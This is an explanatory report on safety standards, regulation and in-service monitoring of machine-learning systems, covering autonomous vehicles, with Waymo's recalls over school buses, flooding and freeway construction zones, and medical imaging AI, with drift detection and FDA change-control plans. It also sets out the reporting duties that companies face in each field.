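Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. Hazards with the highest rating have the strictest requirements. The system must detect a fault and reach a safe state within a set time. The standard also recommends fault injection.

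For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Showing that by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of components. No comparable rates exist for how often a neural network will fail to recognise an overturned truck.

ISO 21448 covers that second problem. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as glare, that make a working system behave dangerously. They then improve the system or restrict its use, and test it to show that the remaining risk from known and unknown conditions is acceptable. Exponent found no fault in the usual sense in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, which illustrates why both standards are necessary.

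Gauerhof pointed out in her 2022 thesis, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, that neither standard explicitly explains how to make machine learning safe. Engineers usually trace each safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but a trained network has no line of code for recognising pedestrians. She also warned against using benchmark rankings as safety evidence, since the top-ranked method may still not be good enough.

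ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fills part of this gap. It extends the two older standards with requirements for training data, model testing and checks during operation. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement to publish than a full standard.

UL 4600, written mainly by Koopman, has a broader scope and prescribes less. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many hazards and weaknesses that the argument has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no required number of test miles or maximum crash rate, so a lenient assessor can accept a safety case that follows the standard's format but rests on weak evidence.

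In 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance on machine learning systems that assist a person or work alongside one. It leaves more autonomous systems for later, so it does not cover an aircraft that has nobody to take over. Applicants must define the model's operational design domain, document how they selected the data and trained the model, and monitor whether inputs stay within that domain. They must also show that the crew can understand the output and know what to do when it is unreliable. The guidance addresses the human part of failure handling more directly than ISO 26262 does.

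### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risk, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

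The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Those products included medical devices when the Act passed in 2024.

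Article 14 does not apply directly to self-driving cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle legislation. However, the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The EU's existing regulation on fully automated vehicles combines tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to its preamble, automated driving systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone.

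### The UN regulation on automated driving

The new UN rules take a similar approach. They come in two versions because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards. Members of the UN vehicle forum approved both versions on 24 June 2026, but neither was binding at that point.

The version under the 1958 agreement is draft UN Regulation No. 185. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the agreement's parties six months to object. The regulation will therefore take effect in late January 2027, not in about a month as UN News expected, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would block it. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour.

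The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has its own version of the rules, a global technical regulation. Members of that agreement do not have to recognise each other's approvals. Each country that voted for the rules must start the process of adopting them into national law, but can decline to adopt them if it explains why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Neither version covers driver-assistance systems, so Level 2 cars are unaffected.

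Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, write a safety case, and test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They will also have to keep monitoring their cars after release. Amendments proposed in June 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require them to document the limits of each simulator and describe how the system responds to failures, for instance with a fallback, redundancy or the removal of a function. Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. Under proposed guidance for the regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests could take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Tests outside it are especially useful for checking failure handling, because they show whether the car detects that it should no longer be driving itself.

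### Do the rules require proof that oversight works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that laws often require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. He reviewed 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require, and that the presence of a human can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed that agencies should have to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

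Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment supports his concern, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Even if a hospital warned its radiologists about automation bias and gave them a button to reject suggestions, wrong suggestions could still mislead them to a similar extent.

Article 14 of the AI Act demands effective oversight, and Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Together, these could oblige developers to measure how often people catch a system's errors. But the Act does not set a minimum success rate or say how many people developers must test, so much will depend on the technical standards and how strictly regulators read the law.

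The same question arises for the car's fallback under the UN rules. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on when a manufacturer has tested the fallback response enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the manufacturer should explain its choice of scenarios and justify their number. The revised text no longer mentions how many users should take part or how to calculate a statistical sample size.

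There are good reasons not to set a single number. A robotaxi and a motorway system need different tests, and manufacturers may tune a car to pass a known test without making it safer elsewhere. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* also treats the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology, although the FIA, a motoring federation, supports them.

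These reasons do not justify leaving out the statistics. An annex to ISO 26262 accepts a test in which all 20 drivers handle a situation safely as basic evidence that drivers can control it. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, but an assessor who reads only that all 20 drivers passed may not realise this. Regulators could require manufacturers to state the number of trials, the number of failures and the resulting upper bound for each link in the chain, without prescribing any particular test. They can still do so, because the UN working group's agenda for 7–11 December 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the provisions on safety cases and user safety.

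## Monitoring and correcting systems in service

Once a system is in service, it also meets situations that its developers did not choose for their tests before release. They can learn from these by recording what happens and tracing each failure to its cause. Until a fix is ready, they can restrict where or when the system operates. After installing the fix, they still have to check that the failures have stopped.

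### What to record

A driverless car's sensors produce far more data than the car can upload, so the software usually keeps the last minute or so and continually overwrites it. The car saves that recording permanently after events such as a monitor's alarm, a switch to a fallback, a request for remote assistance or a near miss. Engineers often identify near misses by the time to collision, which is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 10 metres from a cyclist and closing at 8 metres a second has 1.25 seconds left. A developer might save every event with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

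The developer also needs to count ordinary encounters to work out how often the system fails. Ten illegal passes of school buses is a failure rate of 10% if the fleet met 100 stopped buses, but only 0.01% if it met 100,000.

Logs of this kind leave out silent failures, because nothing triggers the car to save the data. Staff can find some by reviewing a random sample of uneventful driving. Software can find others by using later detections to check earlier ones. If a car first detects a parked truck from 20 metres away, the truck was also there when the car was 60 metres away, so the recording contains a late detection. This method doesn't help when the model never detects an object, or when the car perceives everything correctly but breaks the law.

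### Reports from outside

Some school buses carry cameras on their stop arms, the folding signs that tell other drivers to wait, to photograph vehicles that pass while the arm is out. In the Austin incident, a remote operator wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. That bus had stop-arm cameras, according to the NTSB. Because such cameras share no software with the car, they can record a violation that the car's software treated as correct driving.

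The federal investigation into how Waymo cars behave around school buses also began with evidence from outside the company. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it and along its other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation on 17 October, lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

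Two independent lists of failures can give an estimate of how many are on neither. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 12 illegal passes, school cameras find 20, and eight passes are on both lists. The cameras found eight of the company's 12, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all passes, the total is:

12 × 20 / 8 = 30

The two lists contain 24 different passes, so about six are missing from both. This method, which ecologists also use to count fish, underestimates the total if both sources tend to miss the same events, for instance because buses without cameras run on routes that the company also checks less often.

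### The school-bus recall

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road.

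The failure was in prediction and planning, so a monitor that checked only whether the car had detected the bus would not have flagged it.

Waymo's first known case was also on 22 September. The company found it through its own monitoring and says the car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, so it may not be the Atlanta case. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

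By then the fix was already in doubt. Austin's school district had listed 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district the problem was fixed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo said it believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance", Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*. By early January the district had counted 20 passes, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

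On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. NHTSA found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency describes "a large number of reported incidents", but the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

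The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the fix included perhaps 35 school weeks. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%, and the rate per car by more, because the fleet grew in the meantime. Still, the fix was supposed to keep cars stationary, and some clearly drove on.

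Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer and schools are closed for much of the summer.

The later incidents may have other causes. The remedy stopped cars from putting a bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but in the Austin incident in January, a human gave the wrong answer. An engineer who checks only whether the original software error is gone could call the fix a success while cars still pass buses. NHTSA's query covers both the adequacy of the remedy and the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

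### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. A better monitor would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water and its fallback was too weak.

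The same day, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The recall, filed on 6 May, covered 3,791 vehicles. The restriction was an interim remedy, and NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report describing the final one.

Narrowing the domain is the quickest correction available because it does not require retraining or retesting a model, but it depends on knowing in advance where the danger will be. Waymo's earlier restriction did not exclude enough. About two weeks after the recall, the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

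New California rules let emergency officials, as well as the company, narrow a fleet's operating domain. Officials can send an electronic request for the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. A year later it had stopped doing so everywhere:

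| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Cars start to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
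| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes the events up to June. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to planned closures. The Bay Area events still occurred a month later. Waymo attributes them to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

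The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Expanding remote help was sensible because detection will never be perfect, so some cars will still enter zones where workers may be standing a few metres away.

One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS that the Waymo robotaxi he was riding in sped up in a construction zone in May while police followed it (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). If his account is right, the car sped up when a fallback should have slowed it down.

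The figures for October and November come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited incidents in which three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May. The DMV's freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

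Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. A spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

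On 19 November, Waymo also filed a recall for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something blocked its view of the officer (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the officer had signalled the car to stop, and it moved off when passing traffic hid him. The crash was on 8 May, and Waymo finished the software update on 6 November. If the AutoSpies account is correct, the car discarded the officer's signal when it could no longer see him, much as Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history in Tempe.

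### How to tell whether a fix worked

Suppose a fleet has 13 incursions in four million freeway miles before a fix, or 3.25 per million. If the fix changes nothing, the chance of no incursion in the next m million miles is e^(−3.25m), which falls below 5% at about 920,000 miles. Driving that far without an incursion is therefore good evidence of some improvement. To show that the rate has fallen by at least 90%, the fleet would have to drive 9.2 million miles without one.

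The calculation assumes that incursions are independent, but Waymo's were not. Thirteen of its cars entered closed roads on only three dates, and seven of those cars did so on a single day in one region. If each date counts as one event, there were three events in four million miles, and the required distances grow to four million and 40 million miles.

When one car enters a closed lane, the company can immediately mark that lane as closed for every other car. This simple safeguard might have prevented some of the clustered entries, but Waymo's filings don't show how far apart in time the cars were, so it is unclear how many.

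Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the June software. It probably based this decision mostly on simulation and supervised driving, since a fleet could hardly gather enough evidence in nine days of driverless service. A gradual return would have limited the risk, for instance by allowing freeways only in daytime at first, when there are fewer closures.

The June fix was not enough to prevent the 11 incidents in October and November. It is unclear whether it helped, because neither recall filing gives the number of freeway miles driven before and after the fix.

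### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers, according to company data in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. A year earlier, the company put the figure at 91% and claimed 80% fewer crashes causing any injury.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crashes per driverless mile with the rate for human drivers in the same cities, calculated from police records and traffic estimates. Waymo's researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious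 injuries per mile than human drivers did (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%).

The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. For example, if Waymo had one such crash over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, the estimated reduction would be 95%, but the true figure could be as low as 72%.

Deaths are rarer still, and Koopman has long argued that Waymo had driven too few miles to support claims about them. At the national rate for human drivers of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better. NHTSA put Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles in July 2025, and the objection weakens as the fleet drives more. But the national rate includes fast rural roads, so a fair comparison with city streets would require even more miles.

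The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. That makes it the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its streets, but the comparison doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober person in a new car. The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplies the mileage, although outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports. The study covered only ordinary streets, so it gives no evidence about freeways.

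Independent analyses support part of the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. A CNN report carried by Scripps News counted hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights. Waymo called them largely isolated. CNN's count is not adjusted for mileage, so it cannot be used to dispute the crash rate.

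A low crash rate does not show that the fallbacks work, because a car rarely needs them and a failure rarely injures anyone. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 80% fewer, or 0.8. The fleet drives two million miles a week, so it has 1.6 injury crashes a week. Suppose also that a car needs its fallback once every 100,000 miles, the fallback fails half the time, and one failure in 100 injures someone:

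2,000,000 / 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1 injuries a week

Half of all fallbacks had been failing, but a perfect fallback would lower the fleet's total only from 1.6 to 1.5 crashes a week. That difference would be too small to notice in the crash statistics.

The same arithmetic explains why repeated fallback failures do not make the fleet more dangerous than human drivers. People also pass stopped school buses, and on the January morning in Austin, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. To compare the two groups on this behaviour, a researcher would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

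Fallback failures still deserve serious attention even when the average is low. Human mistakes are mostly separate events, while a bad software release gives every car in the fleet the same fault on the same day. The resulting injuries could also fall on different people, such as road workers, who gain little from safer intersections elsewhere.

### Drift in hospitals

A road accident is usually obvious at once, but a cancer missed by an image-reading model may not be discovered for two or three years. By then the model may have read hundreds of thousands of other scans. Hospitals therefore use immediately available signs to watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change in a model's inputs or performance.

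The easiest sign to track is how the model's scores are distributed. A common measure, the population stability index, divides the scores into bands and compares the share in each band now (a) with the share when the hospital approved the model (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If the shares of low, medium and high scores change from 80%, 15% and 5% to 60%, 25% and 15%, the index is 0.22. By convention, analysts investigate values above 0.1 and treat those above 0.25 as a major change.

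In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial model on past mammograms from a British regional screening programme that had examined 55,916 women. With the threshold they had chosen beforehand, the model would have recalled 48.3% of women for more tests, compared with 5.0% in the real service. Adjusting the threshold to local images reduced the model's recall rate to 13.0%.

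The share of women the model would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, although neither the women nor the model had changed. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, the model would have flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening found and 34.1% of the interval cancers. The study was retrospective, so the error affected no patients.

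A hospital could catch a jump like this within a day. If it examines 100 women a day and the model normally flags 13, the daily count will usually vary between 6 and 20 by chance, so a count of 39 would be a clear alarm.

A fall in accuracy is much harder to detect. Suppose the share of cancers that the model flags drops from 90% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the clinic would need about 70 confirmed cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 women, collecting that many would take more than five months, even if doctors could identify every missed cancer immediately.

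The score distribution can also give a wrong impression of the model's accuracy. It can change harmlessly when a clinic starts to see older patients, if the model works well for them, and it can stay the same while the model misses more cancers in one group and raises more false alarms in another. To catch some of these problems, a hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's answer. This takes extra reading time but provides reliable labels within days.

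### Planned changes and the FDA

Retraining the model is often the obvious remedy for drift. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can delay a fix for months. A 2022 change in the law allows the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for three documents: a description of each planned change, a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the new version, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. For example, a plan for a chest X-ray tool might allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained for a new make of scanner only if it detects at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images.

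This rewards a manufacturer for defining success before seeing the results. Waymo's recall filings, by contrast, describe what each update changed but not what result would have shown the update had failed.

A plan should also include testing the model together with the rest of the system, such as a safety monitor or a rule for second readers. Retraining can change how well they work together, as it did in Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car.

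The FDA is less firm about monitoring after approval. In January 2025, it issued non-binding draft guidance that encouraged manufacturers to include a plan for monitoring performance in use. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including how to detect drift and who should respond to it. These basic questions were still open even though hospitals already used hundreds of such devices. Manufacturers also can't monitor much without data from hospitals, which have reasons to be careful with patient records.

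### What companies have to report

Reporting duties mostly begin with harm:

| Field in the US | What companies must report | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Crashes above a set severity; safety defects | Near misses, monitor alarms, how often fallbacks succeed |
| Medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | Number of scans read, drift measurements, most missed findings |
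| Aviation | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Names of people who report near misses voluntarily |
| Gun detection in schools | No comparable federal duty | Number of alerts and false alarms |

When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and five days later filed the report required by the federal crash-reporting order. The order doesn't cover a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why the school-bus investigation started from a news report. California has closed part of the gap by letting police cite the company for a driverless car's traffic violations, though somebody still has to notice the violation.

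Makers of medical devices have to report malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt. On paper, this is broader than the rule for cars, but a radiologist who overlooks a tumour after the software marked the scan as normal may regard it as her own mistake and never report the software. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, and the FDA publishes the reports. These don't include the number of scans the device has processed, so they can't be used to calculate how often it fails.

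Aviation offers a better model for reporting near misses. Pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of them in a searchable database. People report their own mistakes because they gain some protection from penalties. The model suits robotaxis less well, because a robotaxi has no driver who might feel obliged to report a mistake or want that protection, and its company has commercial reasons to keep the data private. The duty to report would have to fall on the company.

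The most useful addition would be a count of how often each fallback was needed and how often it worked. For example, a company could report how many closed lanes its cars encountered and how many they entered, or how many stopped school buses they encountered and how many they passed. These figures would reveal less about a company's technology than the intervention rates it refuses to publish, and they would let a regulator see within weeks whether a fix was working.
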